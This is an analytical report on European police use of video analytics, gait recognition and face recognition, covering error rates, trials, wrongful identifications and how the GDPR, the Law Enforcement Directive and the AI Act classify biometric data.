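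A filter for a red jacket and a backpack returns everyone who seems to fit, so an investigator has to rule out the innocent ones. The filter may also miss the right person. If poor light makes the jacket look brown, or the suspect has put the backpack down, the suspect does not appear in the results and the investigator may never open the recording. Solarczyk Krausová, in *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*, calls this kind of risk "silent omission". A wrong result at least appears on the screen, where somebody can question it. The French inspectors noted that rotating or moving cameras disturb BriefCam's detection, and that night footage gives poorer results.

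BriefCam can also search from a photograph, using its "similarity of appearance" function to find figures that resemble the person pictured. This is in effect a form of re-identification. According to Duthe and colleagues, the manufacturer's original technology compares pixels and creates no templates. Whether the comparison still uses biometric data is a separate legal question.

### What European police have done

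European police have used attribute search in hundreds of investigations, but there are few documented cases of them identifying someone by gait in a real investigation. In the table, "operational use" means police used the method in real investigations, and "court evidence" means a court admitted a result. A "trial" is a test with the authorities that might use the method, and "research" covers studies and development.

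| Where | Method | Grade | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, police and gendarmerie | Attribute search and similar appearance | Operational use | From 2015 |
| Bulgaria | Attribute search | Operational use | From 2019 |
| Italy | Attribute search | Operational use, occasional | Reported around early 2024 |
| Germany, Federal Police | Attribute search | Trial, probably permanent from 2024 | 18 months |
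| Unnamed EU country | Gait and body measurements | Court evidence | Reported in 2025 |
| PopEye, with Finnish and Romanian authorities | Gait with other biometrics | Trial | Three years |
| Frontex | Gait | Research | 2021 |
| Czech interior ministry | Search of video and photographs | Research | Paper published in 2026 |

#### BriefCam in France

French police turned to this software because they could no longer watch all the footage they collected. After the terrorist attacks by Mohamed Merah in 2012, one investigator spent a year and a half watching 10,000 hours of video. After the riots of June 2023, gendarmes collected about 26,000 hours in a single municipality.

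The inspectors counted 177 uses of BriefCam by the police between 2015 and 2023, 31% of them by one unit in Toulouse, and 386 by the gendarmerie in 2022 and 2023. The two forces had 57 working licences. These figures depend mostly on officers' memories, because the software deletes its log after 365 days and the log does not show which functions officers used. The true number of uses is probably higher.

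In one case, a man on a scooter attacked somebody, and the cameras were too far away to show his face but showed his two-coloured T-shirt with an unusual design. Over the following days, police seized hundreds of hours of the city's video and searched it for a similar figure. Almost ten days after the attack, BriefCam found someone in an identical T-shirt, and inquiries in that area led to an arrest. The inspectors considered the search indispensable to the arrest. They mention no other evidence against the man, although many people may have owned the same T-shirt. As in the case of David P., evidence that did not depend on appearance would have tested the match better.

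In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police were secretly using the video analysis software BriefCam, and the French data protection authority, CNIL, began an inspection. CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) accepts that investigators may analyse recordings with such software in a criminal inquiry if they meet the conditions of a 2012 decree on software that combines information from an investigation. A magistrate must authorise the use, and the force must send CNIL a declaration of conformity and an impact assessment beforehand. The national police had used BriefCam since 2015 but did not send their declaration until December 2023. The gendarmerie's criminal intelligence service had used it since 2018 and sent its declaration in October 2024.

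The inspectors found that officers had never mentioned BriefCam in the case files or asked a magistrate for specific permission to use it. This matters more to a defendant than a late declaration, because a lawyer who saw only the original images in the file could not know that software had selected them, or ask what it had left out.

The regulator also found one unlawful face search. While investigating the 2023 riots, police loaded photographs of suspects, some from the national file of criminal case histories, into BriefCam. The software found several of these people in street footage, but further inquiries ruled out their involvement and police arrested none of them. The manufacturer had added face recognition in an update that the ministry had not requested. The regulator relied on officers' statements that this happened only once, because it could not confirm this from the logs.

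CNIL gave the ministry two months to send the missing declarations and assessments and to block face recognition in all such software. In its inspection summary, CNIL (2024) reported no live use of video analysis by the police or gendarmerie. The gendarmerie had already suspended BriefCam on 17 November 2023 and uninstalled it, according to a ministry answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The state has developed a replacement, Système V, with similar search functions but no face recognition. Seven units were testing it in early 2024.

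#### Other countries and Europol's advice

The French inspectors also asked police in other countries what video analysis software they used. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, published the answers online in *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (2025). They describe the situation around early 2024. Bulgarian police had used BriefCam under a 2019 ministerial decree, and Sofia's municipal security centre and the national security agency also had access. Italian forces used it occasionally. The municipal police in Riga were buying it and planned to use it for face recognition and behaviour analysis as well.

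Germany's Federal Police had tested a different product, Investigator by Digivod, for 18 months. It searches for people by apparent age and sex, and for colours, bags, text and logos, and includes face recognition. The force used it only to investigate serious listed offences and judged that it added considerable value. Two offices were to run searches for the rest of the force.

Police in Croatia, Greece, Ireland, Poland and Slovenia said they had no such software. Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain had not answered. None of the European forces that replied described searching by gait, though the questions were about video analysis in general.

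Some German police also use software that recognises types of movement, such as a punch or a stabbing, and raises an alarm. The software is meant to detect these events, not to recognise the people involved. A project in Mannheim began in 2018, Hamburg tested the technology in one square in 2023, and in 2025 Hesse announced a system for railway stations in Frankfurt.

Europol, the EU's police agency, published advice on video analytics in early 2025, based on work that national police experts presented in March 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Europol releases report on ethical use of AI video analytics*, Europol advised that forces should introduce the software only after engaging with the public, for defined uses and with a senior officer's approval. Europol found the software useful in serious investigations but warned that it could lead to live face recognition.

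The advice is not binding, but it describes quite precisely what went wrong in France. Some local units bought BriefCam after officers saw it at a trade fair, and nobody assessed its legal status first. A later update added face recognition.

#### Gait evidence in a murder case

The most detailed account of gait evidence in a recent European case is Biometric Update's *Gait, body structure biometrics accepted as court evidence in EU murder case*. It describes a murder filmed by two unsynchronised night-vision cameras in an EU country that the article does not name. The cameras were about 30 metres away, and the killer's face covered only 10 by 5 pixels. The case did not involve a database. Police had two suspects and wanted to know which of them had fired the gun.

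Cursor Insight, a company that sells motion analysis, obtained reference recordings of both suspects and compared them with the murder video. One recording came from a shop's security camera and did not show the whole body. The company can use more than 150 measurements of movement and body dimensions in a laboratory, but only 31 were usable because the footage was poor. Thirty of them pointed to the same suspect and one did not point to either. The court accepted the company's report as evidence, and in September 2025 the case was heading for trial.

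Thirty out of 31 is weaker evidence than it seems, because measurements of this kind partly repeat one another. A taller person, for example, tends to have longer legs, longer arms and a longer stride. The comparison also asked only which of two people fitted better, so most of the measurements could still have favoured one of them even if neither had fired the gun. The court admitted the report, but that did not mean it found the report correct.

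All the accuracy figures come from the company. Its marketing manager, Ákos Molnár, gave an equal error rate below 0.1% for the technology, 1.7% for a calculation from a single step, and an accuracy of "around 99 percent" for more steps but only 30 measurements. The murder video most closely resembles the last case. An accuracy of 99% means about one error in 100, at least ten times the first rate he gave, and even 99% may be optimistic for dark footage from 30 metres away.

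Cursor Insight's chief executive has said that courts respond well to the company's reports because they explain the method and show the comparison visually, according to Forensic Focus' *Tamas Zelczer, CEO, Cursor Insight*. But Ivan Birch, a professor who works as a forensic gait analyst, told a conference in 2022 that it is "not true in the forensic context" that gait analysis can identify people, as reported in Biometric Update's *Gait analysis forensics following other biometrics into the courtroom*. Forensic analysts have long compared walks by eye, and courts have heard their evidence in several criminal cases. Gait evidence can still support or weaken the claim that a known suspect is the person in a video, which is far easier than finding an unknown person among thousands.

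#### Gait at the border

Border authorities are interested in gait recognition because it could identify travellers without stopping them. A 2021 study published by Frontex, the EU's border agency, concluded that video, radar and floor sensors could all be used to recognise a person's walk. It acknowledged that gait alone may be less accurate than other biometrics and suggested combining it with three-dimensional face recognition, according to The Record's *Europe launches 'gait recognition' pilot program to monitor border crossings*. The study listed as an advantage that people do not have to cooperate, which also means they may not know they have been identified.

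The EU then paid €3.2 million for PopEye, a three-year project to identify moving people from up to 200 metres away by combining gait with other biometrics. The partners include the Finnish interior ministry, Romanian border authorities and research institutes, among them Idiap, the Swiss institute where Komaty and colleagues work. Their tests covered only half of PopEye's target distance, and current systems already failed with raised cameras and at low resolution. To reach its target, PopEye will therefore need better lenses, better software or a combination of features that it has not yet shown to work.

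Frontex's 2022 report on the future of travel treated gait recognition as too immature for anyone to determine its impact, according to Chiusi (2026) in *The Seamless Surveillance Machine*. Chiusi also asked the agency for the results of a 2019 trial of biometric checks on moving travellers at Lisbon airport. Frontex described the trial as successful but said it had no final report.

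## Judging how far a match can be trusted

Researchers have tested face recognition far more thoroughly than gait recognition, and their tests measure two kinds of error. A false match occurs when the system reports two different people as the same person. A missed match occurs when it fails to connect two recordings of one person. Because the threshold affects both, a figure for one error means little without the other at the same setting. The rates also have different denominators:

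| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Pairs above the threshold | All comparisons between different people |
| False positive identification rate | Searches that return somebody | Searches for people who are not in the database |
| False negative identification rate | Searches that fail to return the right person | Searches for people who are in the database |
| Share of false alerts | Alerts for the wrong person | All alerts |

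A police force or manufacturer that quotes "an error rate of 0.1%" may mean any of these. Someone stopped in the street because of an alert needs the last one, which depends on both the software and the number of wanted people who walk past.

### How false candidates grow with the database

If p is the false match rate and N the number of stored faces, a search returns p × N false candidates on average. In the earlier example of 600,000 faces and one false match per million comparisons, that is 0.6 false candidates per search, and about 45% of searches return at least one. These rates are assumptions, not measurements of any police system.

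Suppose police make 1,000 searches and the wanted person is missing from the database in 600 of them. About 271 of those 600 would return only innocent people. A threshold ten times stricter would cut that to about 35, but police would miss more people who are on file.

The result also depends on how often the wanted person is in the database. The next table assumes that the software finds 90% of the wanted people who are in it.

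| Result of 1,000 searches | Wanted person on file in 400 | Wanted person on file in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| List includes the right person | 360 | 90 |
| List has only innocent people | 289 | 411 |
| Empty list | 351 | 499 |

With the same software, the share of non-empty lists that include the right name drops from 55% when the wanted person is on file in 400 searches to 18% when the person is on file in 100. The lower figure may be closer to practice in some places. According to the Austrian Parliament, investigators confirmed an identification in 113 of the 1,079 cases that Austrian police searched in 2020, or about one in ten. Some of the other searches may have found the right person without investigators being able to confirm it.

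Criminal investigators usually set the similarity threshold at or near zero so as not to miss anyone, according to Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluierung der Erkennungsgenauigkeit am Markt erhältlicher Gesichtsidentifizierungssysteme* (2019), the test of four products for the BKA. The false positive identification rate is then 100%.

### Why most live alerts can be false

In a live search, nearly everyone who passes the camera is innocent. Suppose 100,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of the others and detects 80% of the wanted people, it produces about 100 false alerts and 8 true ones, so about 93% of the alerts are wrong. If 100 wanted people walked past instead of ten, there would be 80 true alerts and still about 100 false ones.

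Fortune (2020) reported that the Metropolitan Police in London put their facial recognition system's false positives at 0.1%, while an independent evaluation found the system wrong 81% of the time. The figures probably differ because the police counted errors as a share of all faces scanned and the evaluators counted them as a share of alerts. The 81% is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, while the 0.1% helps to estimate how many innocent people a deployment will affect.

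### The trial at Berlin Südkreuz

Germany's Federal Police tested live face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, running three manufacturers' systems on the station's camera feeds. Volunteers who regularly used the station agreed to have their photographs in a test database and carried transponders that logged when they passed. In the first six months, 312 people took part, and the database held good photographs of them. In the second six months, it held pictures of the volunteers from the station's own cameras, to imitate poor photographs of wanted people.

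The main results appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), which contains questions from the Left party and the government's answers.

| Phase and setting | Volunteers detected | False alerts, as a share of people checked |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, average of the single systems | 68.5% | Not given |
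| First phase, all three combined | 76.7% | 0.67% |
| Second phase, alert if any system reports a match | Over 80% | 0.34% |
| Second phase, alert only if all agree | About two thirds | 0.00018% |

The Federal Police concluded that two of the three systems were suitable for practical use, but supported this with the systems' combined rates. A force that bought one product could not expect to detect 76.7% of wanted people. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called the results unconvincing and accused the police of deliberately making them look better.

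Combining the three systems also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. At least one system would then have detected about 97% of the volunteers, but the actual figure was 20 points lower. The systems must often have missed the same people, perhaps because those people were looking down or the light was poor. Buying a second or third product does little to prevent such failures.

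On the days that officials reviewed in the second phase, the government counted 6,760 false alerts among about 2 million people checked, which matches the rate of 0.34%. For the first phase it reported 4,397 false alerts among about 930,000 people. That is 0.47%, not the published 0.67%, and the government did not explain the difference. The test cameras recorded about 26,000 people a day, so a rate of 0.34% would produce about 88 false alerts a day at that one installation.

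If all three systems had to agree, the police would have received one false alert about every three weeks. This is the trial's most encouraging result, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on only about four false alerts on the days that officials reviewed. The police would also have missed about a third of the wanted people.

In December 2017 the German broadcaster DW reported an early result of 0.3% false identifications. Kerstin Demuth of the privacy group Digitalcourage called it "catastrophic" because of the number of travellers. The interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, replied that conventional police work also makes mistakes. That is fair for a single stop, but officers on patrol do not compare every passer-by with a list of wanted people.

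The trial results probably also overstate the systems' accuracy. The volunteers knew about the cameras and may have looked towards them more than other travellers would. The government told the volunteers to behave naturally and saw no reason to expect different results in real use, but it did not survey them or measure the effect. The second phase used pictures from the same camera system that later had to recognise the people in them. The government did not see this as a problem because other stations have similar cameras, but a photograph of a wanted person may come from a phone or a shop camera.

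### What independent tests of face search show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images they cannot see. According to Fraunhofer IGD, the best software in 2018 failed to rank the right person first in only 0.3% of searches against 1.6 million mostly good photographs. NIST has continued the tests, and the leading products have since improved.

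Face recognition products differ widely in accuracy. In Fraunhofer IGD's test with good frontal photographs, the two best products left the right person out of the first 100 candidates in about 0.3% of searches, while the weakest did so in 3.2%. A buyer who relies on a general claim that face recognition is accurate could therefore end up with ten times as many missed matches as necessary. When the researchers combined the candidate lists of two products, the best pairs made about half as many errors as the best single product.

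Image quality mattered surprisingly little, within limits. Glasses made no significant difference, nor did turning the head up to 30 degrees to the side or tilting it up to 20 degrees. But for half-profile pictures from police files, the best product's rate of missed matches rose tenfold, to 3%. When the researchers artificially degraded frontal photographs, the best systems coped until the damage was severe.

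All these pictures came from police photography or cooperative volunteers, so the results are closer to a best case than to what a dark frame from a shop camera would give. Leading systems did far worse on the distant faces that Komaty and colleagues filmed outdoors without a zoom lens. Karner (2024) said in a second written answer to parliament that poor images, head position, lighting and partly covered faces lower the scores in Austria's system.

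#### Differences by sex, age and skin colour

The most extensive evidence on bias is NIST's 2019 report *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, who tested 189 algorithms. For many of them, false match rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. People from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia generally had high rates, and Eastern Europeans had low ones. Women had more false matches than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

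Missed matches varied less between groups than false matches did, and depended more on the algorithm. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so training data may explain part of the difference between groups. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed little difference, so buyers have reason to ask for results for the exact product and version.

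Such differences can matter a great deal in a police database. Suppose 60,000 of the 600,000 people in the earlier example belong to a minority group whose members falsely match one another ten times as often. A search for someone from that group would return an average of 0.6 false candidates from the group alone, as many as the whole database would produce at the ordinary rate.

Karner said there was no danger of racial profiling because the software does not filter by skin colour, sex or nationality. He had earlier ruled out discrimination because a human always makes the identification. But the differences that NIST measured appear without any such filter, and they affect which faces the examiner receives. In 2019 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights warned in *Facial recognition technology* that higher error rates for women and people of colour could lead to discrimination.

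The two German tests do not help settle the matter for German police. Fraunhofer IGD had no information on the sex of the people in the photographs and did not analyse it. At Südkreuz, the government accepted every adult volunteer who regularly used the station and considered the group representative of travellers there. It gave no results by skin colour. The police could not inspect the algorithms, which the manufacturers treat as trade secrets.

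#### The case for a European testing body

In March 2026 the policy brief *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU* proposed a permanent European capability for testing biometric technology. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large shared databases for borders, asylum and policing, coordinated the brief for the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, with the European Commission, Europol and Frontex. eu-LISA calls current evaluation in the EU "fragmented and inconsistent" and argues that a permanent capability would help authorities buy systems and help users comply with the AI Act. Biometric Update's *EU's tech sovereignty plan may include an independent biometric evaluation platform* reports that the EU has nothing comparable to NIST.

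The argument for a European testing body is persuasive for police searches. Many developers already submit their products to NIST, but NIST works largely with American photographs, and the faces in Germany's police database include those of millions of asylum seekers. Fraunhofer IGD's study shows that a European institute can run such a test on real police images. However, this single study tested 2019 versions of the products and identified them only by letters, so a court cannot use it to judge how well the system in use today performs. A testing body would still cover only the software unless it also measured what examiners do with the results.

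### How well people check the software

Human examiners are the main safeguard in police face searches, and the AI Act's two-person check also relies on them. But people are often bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. In *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, which supports the German rule that only trained experts may use GES on their own.

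Software and people can also correct each other. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared examiners, other people and algorithms on difficult pairs of photographs. Combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' judgements. The examiners judged the pairs without knowing the algorithm's answer, whereas in a police search examiners see faces that the software has already selected.

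Knowing an earlier decision can influence how a person compares two faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a decision, supposedly from a computer or another person, on whether the two pictures showed the same person. Those decisions shifted the volunteers' judgements. The volunteers were not trained examiners, so the effect may be larger or smaller among police specialists. A simple precaution would be to ask the second examiner to compare the faces without seeing the score, the ranking or the first examiner's opinion.

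Some forces also look for people with a natural talent for recognising faces. The Austrian interior ministry (BMI) has run a pilot project with such "super-recognisers", who it says make up 1% to 2% of the population. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, super-recognisers performed well, though generally not as well as trained examiners. Super-recognisers can still be influenced by a computer's suggestion.

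Live alerts leave officers even less time. The German government argued that officers at Südkreuz could spot false alerts by comparing the two pictures, but the trial did not test this. The government also said that a person's ability to compare two faces does not depend on the size of the database. That is true of any given pair, but a larger database supplies closer lookalikes, so the pairs become harder to tell apart.

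### The Austrian held for two months

The arrest of David P. shows how one authority's trust in a score can spread to the next. *Folgeanfrage*, a 2024 parliamentary question to the interior minister from the NEOS member Scherak, describes a gang that paid with counterfeit money in supermarkets. Police took P. for its leader, although the offenders had not incriminated him. After his arrest he spent two months in a Serbian prison before the authorities moved him to Vienna, questioned him, realised he was the wrong man and released him.

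A news agency report published by VOL.AT agrees on the counterfeit money, the two months in Serbia and the warrant from Graz. Karner's answers confirm the face search, the warrant and the date of the arrest. A shop employee had mistakenly picked P. out from photographs, so Scherak's statement that there was no evidence at all of P.'s involvement is too strong.

The ministers contradict each other about what police told the prosecutors. Zadić (2024), then justice minister, told parliament that police had reported a score of 85% to the Graz prosecutors and said that anything above 80% counted as very certain. The prosecutors therefore saw no reason to check further. Karner answered that police had passed on the true score of 76.64% and had never mentioned an 80% rule. The Liezen police station's report of 5 August 2023 should settle the matter, but Karner did not quote it, even though Scherak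 had asked what score it contained.

If Zadić's account is correct, the prosecutors treated the score almost as a probability of guilt, and they also had the wrong score. Karner had told parliament that no score makes a match definite. Even with a correct score of 85%, the prosecutors would not have known how many other people in the database scored nearly as high, or how often the software gives such scores to photos of two different people. Zadić's ministry has no general rules on what a face match must show before prosecutors bring charges, and leaves them to weigh it with the other evidence in each case.

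Biometric Update reported in 2026 that a woman in the United States spent months in jail after a false face match linked her to a crime in another state.

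## Deciding whether gait, build and clothing count as biometric data

EU law sets strict conditions on police use of biometric data, which apply to a search by gait, build or clothing only if the search uses such data. This is not always obvious, as with BriefCam's appearance search, which reportedly creates no templates. EU law also has two definitions of biometric data, and the data used in a search can meet one but not the other.

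### The two definitions

The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive share a definition of biometric data. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is almost the same but leaves out one condition.

| Element | GDPR, Article 4(14), and Directive, Article 3(13) | AI Act, Article 3(34) |
|---|---|---|
| How the data arise | Specific technical processing of personal data | The same |
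| What they describe | Physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics | The same |
| Further condition | They must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person | None |

Under both definitions, an ordinary recording of a street is personal data, but it becomes biometric data only through technical processing, such as when software turns a face or a walk into a template. A detective who recognises a suspect's distinctive limp by eye is not processing biometric data.

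The purpose of the processing also matters under the Directive, because the strict necessity rule in Article 10 covers biometric data only when police process them to uniquely identify a person. If police used gait software only to count the people crossing a square, they would probably fall outside Article 10, even if the software created templates.

The AI Act deliberately omits the GDPR's requirement that biometric data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the Act also has to cover systems that sort people into categories or infer their emotions without identifying them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise describes the Act's concept of biometric data as broader than the GDPR's.

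A police lawyer could still argue for the narrower meaning, because recital 14 of the Act requires its definition to be interpreted in light of those in the GDPR and the Directive. But a recital cannot add a condition that the legislators left out of the article, and recital 14 itself mentions categorisation and emotion recognition, neither of which requires identifying anyone. In a footnote to its February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission concludes that the GDPR's definition continues to apply under data protection law. An official therefore has to decide twice whether the same template is biometric data, once under the Act and once under data protection law.

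Recital 15 lists gait, posture and body shape, along with the face and voice, among the features that software can use to identify people, so a person's build can be a source of biometric data. It does not list clothing.

Sumer, Kindt and colleagues (2024) call the definition of biometric data ambiguous and note that EU laws on border databases, digital identity and payments use yet other terms. In June 2026 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were still preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026).

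### Four searches

The following table gives the likely answer for four kinds of police search.

| Search | Biometric under the Directive? | Biometric under the AI Act? | Comparison with a reference database? | Rules that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait template matched to a named suspect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict necessity; AI Act rules on remote identification |
| Whole-figure template used to follow an unnamed person | Disputed, probably yes | Yes, if it reflects the body | Disputed | General police data rules; strict necessity and AI Act rules on the wider readings |
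| Filter for "red jacket" | No | No | No | General police data rules |
| Clothing search, then face matching | Only the face step | Only the face step | Only at the face step | General rules for the filter; strict necessity and AI Act rules for the face match |

The general police data rules always apply, because footage of people whom police could identify is personal data even before anyone knows their names. Among other things, these rules bar police from collecting more data than their purpose requires.

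#### A gait template matched to a named suspect

A template of how someone walks meets both definitions when police compare it with a known person's. Article 10 depends on what police are trying to do, and here they are trying to identify someone. A force might object that gait software is too unreliable, especially at night, to allow unique identification, but accepting that argument would give people less protection the worse the software was.

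The European Commission accepts in its 2026 draft that a "reference database" may hold the data of a single person. One of its examples is a fugitive's stored gait profile, which police compare with footage from transport hubs. The search would therefore count as remote biometric identification, which the AI Act treats as high-risk and mostly bans when police do it live in public places.

In the murder case, a company measured two suspects against the killer on the video, which is harder to classify. This resembles verification, which the Act leaves off its high-risk list, but verification checks whether people are who they claim to be, and the killer on the video was not claiming to be anyone. The Directive's rules on biometric data apply whether or not this counts as verification.

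#### A whole-figure template used to follow an unnamed person

Lawyers disagree most about person re-identification. Neither the GDPR nor the Directive defines "unique identification". On a narrow reading, software identifies people only if it can establish who they are. A template that mostly describes the clothes someone is wearing that day cannot do that, and two workers in the same uniform may have nearly identical templates. On a wider reading, software identifies someone if it can pick them out from everyone else and recognise them again.

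The European Data Protection Board took the wider view in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020). It discussed a shop that stores templates so that it can recognise customers who return or move to another area, and show them further advertisements. The Board considered this unique identification, even if the shop never learns anyone's name. The guidelines concern the GDPR, but the Directive uses the same words, and being tracked by police usually has more serious consequences for a person than being tracked by a shop.

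The wider reading of "biometric data" is more convincing where the template captures the body as well as the clothes. If a supplier says its product tracks "only clothing", an official can ask for results on recordings in which people changed clothes. If the software still finds them, it must be using something else, such as their build, hair or face.

It is also unclear whether this kind of tracking uses a reference database, and the European Commission's examples are inconsistent. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that following a person, for example to see which way a suspect escapes, can count as biometric identification. In its 2026 draft, it added that the system must compare biometric data with stored biometric data, but accepted that a template made from a single picture of the suspect could serve as the database. In one example, police take an unknown kidnapper's face from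 a witness's video and look for it in footage from cameras along the escape route. The Commission treats this as remote biometric identification, even though police do not know the kidnapper's name. The same reasoning would cover a template of the kidnapper's build.

Two other examples in the draft favour the police. In one, software follows a fleeing suspect by "clothing colour and body outline" without extracting or matching biometric features. The Commission places this outside the high-risk rules, but a body outline is hard to distinguish from body shape, which recital 15 lists. In the other, software analyses footage directly linked to a crime scene to work out what happened. The Commission does not regard this as remote identification, even if the software compares faces, as long as police do not match anyone against an outside database. This exception makes sense for a few cameras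 around the scene, but it becomes difficult to defend if police keep adding footage until it covers half the city.

Until a court decides, it is safer for a police force to treat body templates as biometric data and justify their use as strictly necessary. Doing this when the law doesn't require it would mean some extra paperwork, while wrongly treating the templates as non-biometric would mean the force had processed the data unlawfully.

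#### A filter for "red jacket"

A jacket is not a characteristic of the body. The European Commission uses a similar example in its draft, saying that following a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket does not involve biometric data. A clothing filter also doesn't compare anyone with a reference database.

Article 10 of the Directive also protects data that reveal religious beliefs, political opinions or ethnic origin, so a filter for headscarves or a party's T-shirts may have to meet the strict necessity test even if it uses no biometric data. National law can add conditions. French police, for example, need a magistrate's authorisation to use BriefCam in an investigation, even when they search only for clothes.

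#### A clothing search followed by face matching

If police send the results of a clothing filter to a face recognition system, the face match is biometric and uses a reference database, so all the stricter rules apply to it. The filter still formally counts as an ordinary search, but it determines whose faces go into the second system. An assessment that covers only the face match therefore leaves out how police chose those people.

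Suppose the filter finds 40 people in red jackets and police search all of their faces. With the 600,000 records and one false match per million comparisons used earlier, 40 searches would return about 24 false candidates on average. Some correct matches would also be irrelevant, because they would name people who merely wore a red jacket near the scene. To show strict necessity, police would have to explain why they couldn't first narrow the 40 by time, place or direction of travel.

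The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what the supplier intends a system to do, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A product sold with face recognition is likely to be high-risk even if an officer uses only its clothing filter, while a clothing filter sold separately is not. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that changes when a police force routinely passes results from one product to the other. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties, and a regulator could argue that a force does this by permanently linking the two products.

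### Sorting people by sex, age or origin

A search can use biometric data without trying to identify anyone. Article 3(40) of the AI Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one that assigns people to categories using their biometric data. The definition exempts features that are a necessary technical part of another commercial service, such as a filter that lets online shoppers try on glasses. DATUREX's *Recital 16* lists the Act's examples of categories, including sex, age, hair colour, tattoos, religion and political orientation.

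Many attribute searches therefore mix biometric and non-biometric traits. In BriefCam's list of filters, hats and bags are not biometric, while man or woman and adult or child may be, if the software infers them from the body. The European Commission's 2026 draft describes a witness who saw a thin woman in her mid-thirties, about 160 cm tall, with dark hair and brown eyes. Software that filters footage for people matching this description may be carrying out biometric categorisation, but not remote biometric identification, because it makes no template that could identify anyone.

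Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies only when all these conditions are met, so a system that estimates only age or sex is not banned. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide by a network of digital rights groups, criticises the list for omitting gender, health and disability.

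The ban also has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images, and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Read literally, the second part could exempt every police use, so the ban would have little effect on policing, where it matters most. Recital 30 supports a narrower reading, because it refers to lawfully acquired datasets and gives sorting images by hair or eye colour as an example. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines follow this reading and describe police sorting suspected child abuse images by age, eye colour or scars to help identify victims.

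In those guidelines the Commission draws several other boundaries:

- Categorising people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, is not biometric categorisation.
- Singling out people by a scar or a tattoo is biometric categorisation, but falls under the ban only if the system also infers one of the listed characteristics.
- A system that claims to infer race from a voice, or religion from a face or tattoos, is banned.
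- A system that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not banned.

The distinction between skin colour and race is thin, since a police officer who filters for dark-skinned men will get much the same people as one who filters for a racial group. Article 11(3) of the Directive gives some further protection by prohibiting profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

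Solarczyk Krausová disagrees with the Commission about clothing. Her example of a banned practice is software that scans a demonstration and sorts the participants by ethnicity or religious clothing. The Commission's position is closer to the Act's text, which requires biometric data. Her conclusion may still be right for software that infers religion from a headscarf and facial features together. Even a system that looked only at headscarves would have to comply with the Directive's rules on religious data.

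EDRi and the European Commission also disagree about whether the biometric categorisation that remains legal is high-risk. EDRi says all of it is. The Commission includes only categorisation by sensitive characteristics protected by Article 9 of the GDPR, which do not include sex or age. On the Commission's view, the rules on biometric categorisation would not impose high-risk duties on the supplier of a filter that sorts people by sex.

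### Following someone without learning their name

The main objection to treating unnamed tracking more leniently is that such tracking can have the same effect as identification. A route may show that somebody left a protest, visited a clinic and then met a journalist. Police can also add the name later. EDRi describes biometric mass surveillance as the use of people's biometric data to watch them in an untargeted or arbitrary way, a definition that applies whether or not the police know who they are. The Court of Justice has reasoned similarly about phone location data, which it found can allow precise conclusions about a person's private life.

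Tracking people by gait, build and clothing is arguably less intrusive than searching a face database. Following someone through footage does not expose everyone in a police database to a possible false match, and it does not link the person to old records. A template that relies largely on clothes is also much less useful the next day. If police delete the templates and never try to identify anyone, most people in the footage will suffer no further consequences.

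This reply is persuasive when police use an hour of footage from around a stabbing, but much less so when they trace everyone who left a demonstration and keep the routes. The intrusion depends more on how long police follow people, how many they follow and what they store than on whether they know their names. The reply also fails when police intend from the start to name the person, because the tracking is then the first step in identifying them.

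### France's Olympic video law

France avoided some of these questions by listing what software may detect. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed an experiment with software that analyses images from fixed cameras and drones. The experiment covered sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. A decree of August 2023 listed eight things the software could detect: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the normal flow, entry into prohibited areas, people on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, overcrowding and fires.

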